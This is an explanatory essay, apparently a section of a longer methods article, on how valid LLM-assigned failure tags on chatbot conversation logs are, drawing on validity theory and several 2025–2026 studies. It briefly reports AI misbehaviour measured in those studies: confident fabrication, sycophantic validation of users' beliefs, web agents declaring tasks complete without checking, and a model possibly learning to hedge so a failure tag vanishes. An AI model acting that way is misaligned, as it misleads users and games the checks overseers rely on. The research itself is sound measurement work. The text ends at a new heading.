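# Failure-mode tagging of conversations with language models: constructs and validated labels

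## What a failure tag claims about a conversation

Failure-mode tagging means labeling logged conversations between people and AI chatbots by how they went wrong. Developers have far more conversations than their staff could read, and researchers have public collections of a million or more, so both now use language models to read them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to tag 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 63% of them as containing a failure, and 79% of those failures as invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that something had gone wrong.

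How much we can learn about users from such a figure depends on the claim a single tag represents and how much of that claim a transcript can support.

### One conversation, one tag

In an invented log, a woman in Germany who has bought shoes from a German online shop asks a chatbot how long the law gives her to return them. The chatbot answers without hedging that she has 30 days from delivery, and it cites a paragraph number that doesn't exist. The correct period is 14 days. She types "Great, thanks!" and the log ends.

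Suppose a team uses the tag "misinformed user" when the assistant confidently gave a wrong answer, the user believed it, and the user ended up worse off. Most readers would apply the tag to this conversation without much thought, but they would be making three claims, and the log supports some of them much better than others.

That the answer was wrong is the easy part. The answer is there in the log, and anyone with the statute can compare the two. (It isn't always this easy. Potts and Sudhof ran into transcripts about complex code, in several languages or full of pop-culture references, and concluded that a thorough human review of a single transcript can take extensive research.)

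The claim that she believed the answer is a guess. She would type "Great, thanks!" if she believed it, but also if she had already seen "14 days" in the shop's confirmation email and wanted to close the chat politely, or if she meant to check the answer later.

The log doesn't show whether she ended up worse off. She may send the shoes back on day 20 and lose her refund, or she may send them back tomorrow. The shop may accept returns for 30 days anyway, in which case her false belief does her no harm. Whether she is worse off also depends on what she would have done without the chatbot. If she already believed she had two months, the wrong answer made her belief more accurate.

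Categories in real use combine claims in much the same way. In Potts and Sudhof's scheme, the "confidence trap" covers conversations in which the AI gets something wrong while sounding surer than it should, and the user accepts the answer without challenging it. The danger, they write, is that "the user walks away with wrong information". A reader can check the log for a challenge, but "accepts" and "walks away with" describe the user's state of mind. The evidence for that is often weaker than in the shoe conversation, because in 63% of the transcripts Potts and Sudhof sampled, the user wrote only one message and so never replied to the AI's answer.

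### The vocabulary

The shoe conversation is enough to fix the terms that people use when they argue about tags.

A *failure tag* is a category that someone assigns to a conversation, or to one turn in it, to describe how it went wrong. A *label* is the tag's value for a particular conversation, here the "yes" for "misinformed user" in the shoe buyer's row. The *codebook* defines the tag in writing and gives any rules for awkward cases, such as whether a sarcastic "thanks" counts. The *tagger* is whatever applies the codebook, usually a language model with its prompt and procedure. The procedure is part of the definition because a different procedure gives different tags. In Potts and Sudhof's final procedure, several models first mark each turn for signals such as a user correcting the AI, and Opus 4.6 then assigns the category from a short report of those signals, without seeing the conversation.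 Opus 4.6 would be a different tagger if it read the raw transcript instead.

Being misinformed is a *construct*, a property that people cannot observe directly but infer from what they can observe. The length of a reply is not a construct in this sense, since anyone can count the words.

*Reliability* is how consistently a tagger labels the same conversation. If the tagger is reliable, the shoe conversation should get the same label when the team runs it again tomorrow, rewords the prompt or uses another model. Researchers usually report reliability with kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A reliable tagger can still be wrong. For example, one that takes every "thanks" as proof of belief could consistently mislabel polite sceptics.

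*Per-item accuracy* is how often the label on a single conversation matches an independent standard. For the shoe buyer, a strong standard would combine a consumer lawyer's judgment of the answer with a phone call to find out what she believed and what happened to the shoes. A second annotator reading the same log is a much weaker standard, because he too has only "Great, thanks!" as evidence of what she believed and what happened. Accuracy has two parts that can differ a lot. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the tagger tags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves untagged. *Prevalence* is the share of conversations in which the failure is truly present. A *validated label* is a tag whose errors somebody has measured against an independent standard, for a stated population and a stated use. Few tags meet this definition if the standard must include contacting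 the user.

A *criterion* is an outcome that someone records independently of the tagger and compares with the tags, such as the shop's record of a refund it refused as too late. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the tags as measurements of the construct. For the shoe buyer, the issue is whether a "yes" can be taken to mean that she left misinformed, or only that the chatbot was wrong and she was polite.

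### Is the tag right, and does the category matter?

Someone who doubts a tag may doubt that it is right about this conversation or that its category measures anything worth knowing. In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) call the first issue observational validity, which is whether a procedure correctly carries out a definition. They call the second construct validity, which is whether the definition captures the concept that the research question needs. They check observational validity by holding the definition fixed, even if it is flawed. So a team that hand-checks 500 labels against its codebook learns how well the tagger follows the codebook, but not whether the codebook's definitions capture the right concepts.

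The two come apart in both directions:

| | The category matters | The category is trivial |
|---|---|---|
| **Tags mostly right** | "The code fails the tests that the user supplied", from a script that runs the tests | "Reply exceeds 300 words", from a script that counts |
| **Tags often wrong** | "Misinformed user", from a model that reads only the log | "Reply has a cheerful tone", from a model whose answer changes between runs |

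People tend to dismiss the bottom left cell too quickly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations left the user misinformed. A tagger catches 60 of these and also tags 90 of the other 900, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity 90%. Most of its tags are wrong (90 out of 150). But 40% of the tagged users left misinformed, compared with fewer than 5% of the untagged ones (40 out of 850), so the tags are useful to an engineer looking for bad cases to read. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a tagger when the failure is rare, because this tagger is right about 870 conversations, while a useless one that never tagged anything would be right about 900. The tag alone would still be too weak a reason to write to the shoe buyer and tell her that she had left with a false belief.

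Renaming a tag can move it out of the top right cell. "Reply exceeds 300 words" is trivial and almost error-free. If the same tag is called "overwhelmed user", it seems to be about something that matters, but the word count, though just as accurate, is no longer relevant to the claim. A milder version of the problem arises whenever a tag implies more than its evidence supports. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message prompts from WildChat and compared the original replies with new ones from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share that the taggers marked as "over-delivered" rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. Potts and Sudhof suggest that this may reflect how wordy newer models have become, but a longer reply over-delivers only if the user wanted less, and nobody asked these users, who never saw the new replies.

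Language models have also made the choice of definition more pressing. When coding a large set of texts took a team of people a year, researchers tended to accept whatever measure they could get. Dell and Rambachan point out that where off-the-shelf models do well enough, building a measure takes little effort, and the main difficulty becomes choosing among many plausible measures that may give different answers. A team can write ten strict and lenient codebooks for "misinformed user" in an afternoon and run them all, but it can't learn which one it should use by checking the labels by hand.

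### What it would take for the tag to be valid

Psychologists have argued about this since long before there were chatbots, and they do not agree on what validity is.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* mainly with personality tests in mind, for which no outside outcome could settle what the test measured. On their view, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that ties it to other constructs and, at some points, to observable things. To validate an interpretation of a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and check them. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with students' palm sweating after they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation, but claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might just as well measure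 academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results would make it hard to argue that the test measures ambition.

The network for "misinformed user" would have to yield predictions of the same kind. If someone asks tagged and untagged users the next day how long they have to return their shoes, the tagged ones should get it wrong more often. The tag should be rarer where users can test an answer on the spot, as they can with code. It should have little to do with whether users say thanks, because a tag that appeared wherever they did, whatever the quality of the answer, would measure politeness. Nor should it match factual errors perfectly. Some people who get a wrong answer don't believe it, so a tag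 that fell on exactly the conversations with an error would measure errors rather than misinformed users. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about a scale of attitudes to the church. Churchgoers should score differently from other people, but if the scale separated the two groups too cleanly, it would be measuring attendance rather than attitudes.

Some of Potts and Sudhof's results look like parts of such a network. Visible failures, the ones users react to, are most strongly associated with software development, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to expert users who can spot mistakes and will say so. The explanation is plausible, and the theory should predict this association. But they offer the explanation after seeing the pattern, and Cronbach and Meehl warned against treating after-the-fact rationalisation as validation. The same annotation effort also supplied both the subject labels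 and the failure tags, so part of the association could be *common-method variance*, a link between two measures that arises because one instrument or source produced both.

Cronbach and Meehl were just as wary of treating one measure as the test and another as the truth. In their example, a researcher treats counting dots in a drawing test as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks the result against a psychiatrist's ratings. When questioned, the psychiatrist says he rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is not obviously better evidence than counting dots. Similarly, a human expert who marks the shoe conversation "misinformed user" is giving a second opinion based on the same few words the model read. If her label disagrees with the model's, there is no obvious reason to side with her about what the shoe buyer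 believed.

They doubted that one coefficient could usually express construct validity, but they showed how to put bounds on it. If creativity is, in theory, independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task suggests, more tentatively, that at least 36% is related to it. The true share is then between 36% and 84%. The same calculation would work for a graded "misinformed user" score, with politeness in place of arithmetic and the next-day question in place of the laboratory task, and the range would probably be about as wide.

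According to *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the outcome of the measurement. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three researchers, says more simply that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that scores on the test measure the attribute. Borsboom and his colleagues thought that validity theory had emphasized the wrong question, and that researchers should study the process by which the attribute affects the score rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

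This demand is hard for a failure tag to meet. The shoe buyer's false belief has to leave some trace in the log, and the tagger has to respond to that trace. The only possible trace is "Great, thanks!", which she might have typed without believing the answer, so her belief could change without changing the tag. When a conversation has a single user message, the log ends with the model's reply, so a belief the user forms on reading that reply cannot affect the log. On this account, no tagger that works from such logs can measure whether the user left misinformed, however capable the model behind it. It can still measure whether the answer was wrong and overconfident, since those are properties of the text.

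The network account is less strict here. A user's question often shows that she is a novice, and if novices usually believe confident answers, a tagger could use the question and the answer alone to predict who left misinformed. Cronbach and Meehl would count a successful prediction of that sort as support for the tag. Borsboom and colleagues would have to say that the tag predicts the belief well but does not measure it.

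Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, whose work shaped validity theory in educational testing, apply validity instead to the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. In a 1989 handbook chapter, Messick defined validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support those inferences and actions. Kane turned this into a working method in which researchers write out the argument that leads from the score to the conclusion and the decision, then look for evidence for each step, especially the doubtful ones.

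A "misinformed user" tag can therefore be valid only for a particular purpose. An engineer who uses it to pick 200 logs to read needs little more than for failures to be more common in tagged logs than in untagged ones. A company that announces that 8% of its users left misinformed needs evidence about what users believed as well as what the chatbot told them, and it needs to know the tagger's error rates among its own users. A team that trains its next model to avoid the tag also has to consider that the training may make the tag less valid. The model might learn to hedge answers that are as wrong as ever, and the tag would disappear even though users still came away with false beliefs. Lorrie Shepard described a similar case in education in 1997. If pre-medical students drop humanities courses for science to raise their admission test scores, the scores may stop predicting which students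 will do well in medical school, even though the test hasn't changed.

The camps are closer on method than this suggests. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", never a test, which is close to Messick's view. They also counted studies of how people arrive at their answers as useful evidence, and Borsboom and colleagues want more such studies.

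They disagree mainly about whether the attribute has to exist. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that a test can be valid in Borsboom's sense only if some version of scientific realism is true. Scientific realism is roughly the view that the unobservable things in good scientific theories exist. Kane has answered that in many testing situations, including most of the high-stakes ones, talk of truth seems hollow. Requiring the attribute to exist causes little trouble in the shoe buyer's case, since she either believes she has 30 days or doesn't. It is a stronger objection to a broad category that may group several unrelated problems under one name, because there might be no single attribute for the tag to detect. They also disagree about whether validity comes in degrees. If validity is the truth of a proposition, a tag either has it or lacks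 it, but Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state the degree of validity as definitely as they could.

The causal demand is probably the best place to start with failure tags, whatever one thinks of the philosophy behind it. It takes little effort to ask whether the property a tag names could have made any difference to the log, and a fair number of claims about users' minds will fail this test. For the claims that pass, how much more evidence is worth collecting depends on Kane's question of what someone intends to do with the tag.

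### The same theory in AI evaluation

AI researchers have recently applied these ideas to their own measurements. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticises the field for treating scores on sets of mathematics questions as if they were mathematical ability. The framework that fits tagging best comes from Hanna Wallach and colleagues, who adapted it from political science in 2025, and it separates four things. The concept is everything that people might mean by "misinformed". The systematised concept is one explicit definition, such as "at the end of the conversation the user holds a false belief that she got from the assistant". The instrument is the codebook and tagger used to detect this, and the measurement is the "yes" on the shoe conversation. A wrong "yes" can come from an error at any step between them, and each error needs a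 different fix. In practice researchers often skip the systematised concept. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed eight leading journals from 2022 to late 2025 and found 27 papers in which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept, covering 50 measurement tasks. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers never defined the concept beyond a word or a short phrase. One team asked the model whether a post was offensive and told it to answer 1 or 0, without defining "offensive".

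## How tagging schemes define their failure categories

Two failure-tagging studies from 2026 define what they measure in much more detail. Potts and Sudhof read conversations until they could name the recurring kinds of failure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) started instead with an account of what it means for a person to be disempowered, then asked what signs of it could appear in a chat.

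### Eight archetypes from reading WildChat

WildChat contains 1,039,785 ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which users let researchers publish in exchange for free access. Potts and Sudhof kept the 478,498 in English. They removed conversations that the AI refused immediately or that the WildChat metadata marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then took a random sample of 100,000 from the rest. Their failure rate therefore excludes most jailbreak attempts.

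They first explored the data separately, using rough labels from a Claude Sonnet model as a guide. Each then reviewed a sample of 100 transcripts to help them agree on what to call a failure. They ended up with eight archetypes. The table splits each definition into what a reader can check, looking things up if necessary, and what the reader has to infer.

| Archetype | What a reader can check | What she has to infer |
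|---|---|---|
| The confidence trap | The AI gives a wrong answer without hedging, and the user doesn't challenge it | The user accepted it |
| The silent mismatch | What the user typed and what the AI answered | The user wanted something else, and neither side noticed |
| The drift | The answers move away from the first request | The user still wanted what she first asked for |
| The death spiral | The user repeats or corrects, and the AI keeps giving much the same output | Very little |
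| The contradiction unravel | The AI says one thing, later says the opposite and doesn't acknowledge the change | Very little |
| The walkaway | The log ends without a closing message | The user's goal was still unmet, and she gave up |
| The partial recovery | An error, then a correction | Part of the goal was still unmet |
| The mystery failure | Nothing in particular | The user didn't get what she came for |

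To turn the definitions into a procedure, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled 1,000 transcripts, compared their disagreements and revised their approach, while Potts and Sudhof studied the results and told them which strategies to try. In the first stage of the resulting procedure, these two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for 63 signals, 50 about the AI and 13 about the user. Some signals are close to plain description, such as the AI acknowledging a correction, while others require a good deal of judgement, such as "intent missed" or "silent assumption". In the second stage, Opus 4.6 gets a report of the signals found and where the three models agreed, instead of the transcript. It uses this report to decide whether the conversation contains a failure, whether the failure is visible, invisible or mixed, and which archetypes, possibly several, apply.

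For the shoe buyer's conversation, a good first stage would report a factual error, false confidence and positive feedback from the user. Opus 4.6 could then infer an invisible failure and a confidence trap without being told that the conversation was about shoes. But if none of the first three models detects that the stated German return period is wrong, the report will omit the factual error and the second stage cannot find it.

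Potts and Sudhof chose this procedure because the models agreed with each other much more often when they didn't see the transcript. The prompt for the second stage still describes conversations, with cues such as "user building on incorrect premises", but Opus 4.6 has no conversation to check. The labels therefore depend on how Opus 4.6 links the names of the signals to the names of the archetypes, and anyone who reuses only the written definitions will be measuring something different. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), a second study of WildChat, reprints the archetype definitions.

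Opus 4.6 tagged 49,368 of the 62,557 failed transcripts (79%) as invisible failures, 7,632 (12%) as visible and 5,557 (9%) as mixed, meaning that the user reacted to some problems and missed others. The walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap were each more common than all visible failures combined, and the walkaway was the most common archetype. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor relying on complaints, corrections and negative sentiment would catch only 12% of failures. By their definitions, it should have something to detect in 21% of failed conversations, because users also react in the mixed cases.

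### Silence as evidence

An invisible failure is defined as one that the user "did not catch" or react to, but a log shows only whether the user reacted. If a user notices a mistake and looks up the answer elsewhere without saying so, the conversation is tagged as an invisible failure, even though the definition also says that the user leaves with a false sense of success. The definition counts wrong, off-target or inadequate output as failure but doesn't specify how good an answer must be to count as adequate, so the 63% depends on where Opus 4.6 sets that threshold.

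A failure is visible only if the user reacts to it, so any failure in a conversation with a single user message is invisible by definition. Such conversations appear to account for most of the invisible failures that Potts and Sudhof counted. The two researchers concluded otherwise because about half of the failures in longer conversations are invisible too. However, the visible and mixed failures total only 13,189. If these make up the other half of the failures in longer conversations, then those conversations contain at most about 13,200 invisible failures. The remaining 36,000 or so, nearly three quarters of all invisible failures, come from single-message conversations.

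So the 79% reflects how short WildChat conversations are as well as how users respond to failure. The figure for longer conversations, about 50%, is a better estimate of how often users don't mention a failure when they have the chance. Even that is probably too high, because a log contains no user reply to its last answer.

The "walkaway" category covers conversations that end without resolution and without an explicit sign of failure from the user. Its definition includes the statement that "the absence of a signal IS the signal". The cues are an unresolved goal, a final answer that doesn't fully address the need, no further message from the user and no natural closure. In the 63% of transcripts with one user message, there is never a further message and almost never a natural closure, so the label depends on judging whether the answer fell short. The name "walkaway" implies that the user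 also gave up, but a log with one question and one answer looks the same whether the user gave up or left with what she needed.

Silence is better evidence that the user gave up when the conversation is longer. If someone asks for the same thing three times, gets three poor answers and then stops writing, it is reasonable to infer that she gave up. The definition doesn't distinguish this case from the single question. Potts and Sudhof suggest that the tag is so common because AI failures often lead users to leave abruptly, but many people also end a good chat without a word. They also found that the walkaway isn't especially over-represented in any subject area. We would expect this if the tag mostly marked the end of the log, although a tag this common could hardly be concentrated in one area anyway.

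Two archetypes are hard to reconcile with the idea of an invisible failure. In a death spiral, the user keeps correcting the AI, often with escalating frustration. A partial recovery starts with a failure that the AI or the user identifies. Yet frustration and corrections are what the tagger is meant to look for in a visible failure. The archetypes were meant only for invisible and mixed cases, but Opus 4.6 also gave at least one to each of the 7,632 visible failures, and 30% of these were partial recoveries. Potts and Sudhof counted all of these conversations as visible to avoid inflating the invisible share, which seems the right choice. Since the archetypes also occur in visible failures, they are kinds of failure in general, and a conversation's archetype doesn't tell us whether the user noticed the failure.

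### Disempowerment, defined before the data

Sharma and colleagues define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with those values. An interaction with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. The definition is called "situational" because it excludes how much money or freedom she has, neither of which determines whether she sees her circumstances clearly.

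In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. She might have the facts right, but the AI might pressure her to put economic needs above the environment, against her own sense of what matters. Or she might want to protect the forest and ask the AI to write her public comment, which then doesn't say what she thinks.

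Because the definition comes first, Sharma and colleagues can also state what it excludes. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill, but she isn't disempowered, because she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. Deferring to someone is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or misaligned actions. The archetypes have no such exclusions, and a list of what doesn't count as a walkaway would have helped.

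A definition like this also depends on a contestable view of values. Sharma and colleagues hold that values are personal and that people must discover them for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement for the user's risks disempowering her, even if the substitution is well-intentioned. A reader who thinks that people can be mistaken about what matters, and that good advice sometimes corrects them, will object to part of the construct even if the labels are accurate, but the definition is explicit enough for her to identify that part.

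### Potential instead of harm

The definition is hard to apply because readers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone's authentic values are. If a man asks Claude to write a message breaking up with his girlfriend and sends it unchanged, they can't tell whether it says what he would have wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues therefore measure *disempowerment potential*, meaning that the interaction could disempower the user. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and shapes what the patient understands about her own health, so the visit could disempower her. Whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest.

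Each of the three axes has a scale with the levels none, mild, moderate and severe. In shortened form, three of the four levels look like this:

| Potential for | None | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI is accurate and corrects misunderstandings | It validates questionable beliefs or leaves misperceptions alone | It confirms delusions or provides fabricated information |
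| Value judgement distortion | The AI helps the user clarify her own values | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Action distortion | The user keeps full control, and the AI helps with technical or minor tasks | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions across areas of life |

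Four more scales cover what Sharma and colleagues call *amplifying factors*, which don't disempower anyone by themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. These are authority projection (treating the AI as a superior), emotional attachment, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability. The researchers chose these four, which didn't come from the theory, because they stood out in early looks at real conversations and a single transcript was enough to identify them.

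Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screens out conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user shows malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rates the rest on every scale. Where it finds moderate or severe potential, it also looks for signs that the potential was *actualised*, meaning that the user adopted a distorted belief, made an inauthentic judgement or took a misaligned action. It then writes a structured description of the behaviour. The researchers used Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis tool, to group these descriptions and summarise each group, so they could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

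Sharma and colleagues applied this scheme to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

Measuring the potential for disempowerment removes some of the guesswork, because the log shows both the user's request, such as "Tell me if I'm a good person", and the AI's verdict. But two of the three scales then measure how much the user defers to the AI, which Sharma and colleagues say is not the same as disempowerment. Someone who asks Claude what to text her sister at every step of a quarrel gets the same rating whether the texts save the relationship or leave her feeling that somebody else wrote them. The rates of severe potential are therefore not rates of harm, and Sharma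 and colleagues don't present them as such.

Potts and Sudhof could have done the same by using a tag such as "confident error, unchallenged" instead of "the confidence trap". The tag would be based on the first column of the earlier table and wouldn't require a judgment about what the user accepted. It would sound less alarming, but a tagger with good factual knowledge could apply it correctly.

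The wording of the scales is also a problem. Read literally, the short description of severe reality distortion covers both confirming someone's belief in a government plot and the shoe conversation, in which the chatbot invented a paragraph number. Opus 4.5 again seems to have applied a different definition from the written one. In the groups with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the AI agrees with what the user already believes, and fabrication was rare.

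Most logs don't contain enough evidence to support a rating of "none" as the scales define it. For vulnerability, "none" describes a user in a stable state with adequate support, and for reliance it describes one who functions normally without the AI. A request for help with a spreadsheet gives no evidence about either. In practice "none" has to mean that the tagger saw no sign of trouble, so the finding that about one conversation in 300 shows severe vulnerability covers only cases where the user revealed it. The top of the action scale has a similar limit because the tagger sees one conversation at a time. A user who hands over decisions about her job in one chat and her marriage in another may never be rated "severe".

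Some of the definitions also overlap. The example of moderate authority projection is a user who tells the AI "you know better than me", and the example of severe value judgement distortion potential is "I only trust your ethical guidance". These are nearly the same behaviour. Sharma and colleagues find that potential rises with authority projection, but part of that association comes from the overlap between the definitions.

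The markers of actualised disempowerment come closest to the original definition. For actions, the marker is regret, as when a user sends a message that the AI drafted and later writes "it wasn't me". For beliefs, the markers are signs that the user adopted the false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or filing documents. Sharma and colleagues found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actualised action distortion in 0.018%, and actualised value judgement distortion in none.

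They regard these figures as a likely lower bound because people who regret a message may never return to the chat to say so, and people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it. In their group of actualised reality distortions, most users still believed what the AI had told them. But missed cases make the figures a lower bound only if the tagger rarely finds a marker that isn't there. "You've opened my eyes" is evidence of a distorted belief only when the belief is false, and the chat alone doesn't always show whether a user's suspicions about her ex-husband are unfounded.

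### Starting from logs or from a theory

Each starting point finds things the other would miss. The MAST taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), is a careful example of starting from logs. Six experts studied 150 traces, which are logs of several AI agents working together on a task. They used *grounded theory*, a social science method in which researchers label incidents, group the labels into categories and compare the categories with new data until no new categories appear, a point called saturation. This produced 14 failure modes in three groups. The modes include repeating a step, losing the conversation history and ignoring another agent's input. A reader can find nearly all of these in the trace because there is no user whose beliefs she has to guess.

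Categories built this way depend on the logs that people happened to read. In the systems behind MAST, agents share a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of the MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, don't arise there because each agent holds its own context. The newer scheme also includes failures that MAST lacks, such as an agent never finding out that another agent has the capability it needs. Cemri and colleagues never claimed to have covered every failure, but a team that adopts MAST for a different kind of system should expect gaps.

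The number of logs matters too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has measured whether the popular recommendation to begin with at least a hundred traces is the right number. A failure that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. Severe reality distortion potential occurs in 0.076% of conversations on Claude.ai, so a reader of 100 conversations would have about a 7% chance of seeing a case, and would need to read about 4,000 for a 95% chance. Someone who reads a hundred transcripts without predefined categories will learn a lot about off-target answers, but will probably see no users who believe that the secret services are following them, and has to know what to look for to find such cases.

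Categories derived from theory can miss failures that the theory doesn't cover. The disempowerment scales would miss a death spiral about a broken spreadsheet formula, and most silent mismatches, because these don't involve anyone's values or view of reality. That is acceptable in a study of disempowerment but would be a flaw in a general monitor.

Researchers can now use language models to read far more than a hundred logs before settling on categories. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole grounded-theory procedure in a system called AutoTraceGT. One model reads the log of a single agent's attempt at a task and attaches codes of two to five words, each with a quotation as evidence. A second model groups the codes from a batch of logs into categories. A third, the codebook manager, compares these categories with the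 existing codebook and decides whether to add, merge, split or flag each one. The system stops when the number of new categories stays below a threshold for two rounds in a row, and a last model then describes how the categories relate to each other.

Lu and colleagues compared the automated codebooks with failure types that human experts had drawn up for three benchmarks. The codebooks covered 75% of the human types for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 74% for GAIA, a set of assistant tasks, and 91% for WebShop, a simulated online shop. They also contained categories that the experts lacked, such as GAIA agents announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. The human scheme assigned each failure to one module, such as planning, so it had no category for a failure that fell between planning and execution.

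The comparison is limited because it relies on GPT-5 to decide what counts as a match. The models in the pipeline may also share blind spots, and Lu and colleagues advise readers to treat the categories as hypotheses for human review. Their material is easier to work with than WildChat because, in three of their six collections, the test environment records whether the agent succeeded. This lets them check whether a category is associated with failure. They found, for instance, that web agents failed more often when they clicked a button and declared the task complete without verifying the result. WildChat has no such record, so the tagger must judge whether a conversation failed as well as assign the category.

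### How a scheme can look complete

Potts and Sudhof use the "mystery failure" label to check whether their archetypes leave anything out. Opus 4.6 applied it to only 10 transcripts, which they interpret as a sign that the scheme misses relatively few kinds of failure.

The count is weak evidence for that, because the catch-all's definition includes an instruction to use it sparingly and to prefer a specific archetype "if one fits even partially". One nearly always does, since any unsatisfactory conversation that ends without a complaint is at least partly a walkaway. A tagger that follows the instruction will leave the catch-all almost empty whether or not the other seven categories are well chosen.

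The two-stage procedure adds a second obstacle. In discussing their results, Potts and Sudhof describe the mystery failure differently, as one with no overt or implicit signals. But Opus 4.6 works only from the report of signals. If a failure produced none of the 63 signals, Opus 4.6 would have no reason to suspect it and would probably tag the conversation as a success. Such failures would then be among the 37% of transcripts without a failure tag, which the catch-all doesn't cover.

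One of their tables also fits badly with the count of 10 in 100,000. It lists 93% agreement between the two models on the mystery failure in a sample of 10,000 transcripts, with a kappa of 0.84. If both models used the label about equally often, those numbers imply that they applied it to roughly a third or two thirds of the transcripts. The row is almost identical to the "no failure" row in another table, so it may describe transcripts that received no archetype.

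A simple and more informative experiment would be to delete one archetype, such as the silent mismatch, and run the tagger again. If the conversations that had that tag move into the catch-all, the tagger can detect a gap in the categories. If they spread across the drift and the walkaway instead, an empty catch-all is very weak evidence that the categories are complete.

Saturation has a similar weakness. The codebook manager in AutoTraceGT merges each new category into an existing one whenever it finds a compatible match. The system stops when few new categories appear, so it stops sooner if the manager merges more readily. Human coders who are tired of adding categories can have the same problem. Lu and colleagues show that additions taper off and that repeated runs on different logs produce similar codebooks, which is better evidence than the stopping rule alone. They acknowledge that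 their criterion isn't identical to what qualitative researchers mean by saturation.

### Criteria that change during the reading

Definitions often change while people apply them, although everything above assumes they stay fixed. Shankar and colleagues found this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) and named it *criteria drift*. They asked nine practitioners who had experience building language-model products to create automatic checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5 had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets. The participants graded outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen looked for checks that matched their grades.

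The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they couldn't work out what their criteria were until they started grading. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

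The study included only nine developers, who worked for up to 40 minutes, but its finding matches what teachers report about revising a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The criteria may therefore change again when a new model produces new outputs.

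Drift of this kind happens while people are writing the prompt. A language model that then applies the fixed prompt to 100,000 separate reports doesn't drift in this way, since it has no memory of the earlier ones. In both WildChat and MAST, the changes were partly driven by agreement. Potts and Sudhof had their two models refine their approach to reach greater consensus, and Cemri and colleagues changed, added and merged definitions between rounds of comparing their annotators' labels. Such revision can clarify a vague definition, but it can also remove the part that people disagreed about because it was hard to see. Replacing "the user accepted the wrong answer" with "the user did not object" will greatly reduce disagreement, but the new definition no longer indicates that anyone was misinformed.

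Labels made before the last codebook revision follow a different definition, so a team that wants to use them has to relabel those conversations. One participant in the EvalGen study instead twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A team that runs a monitor for years also needs to keep a fixed set of old conversations and tag it again whenever the codebook changes. Otherwise, if the share of "misinformed user" tags falls from 8% to 5% after an update, nobody can tell whether the chatbot improved or the definition changed.

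## Agreement studies and what they establish

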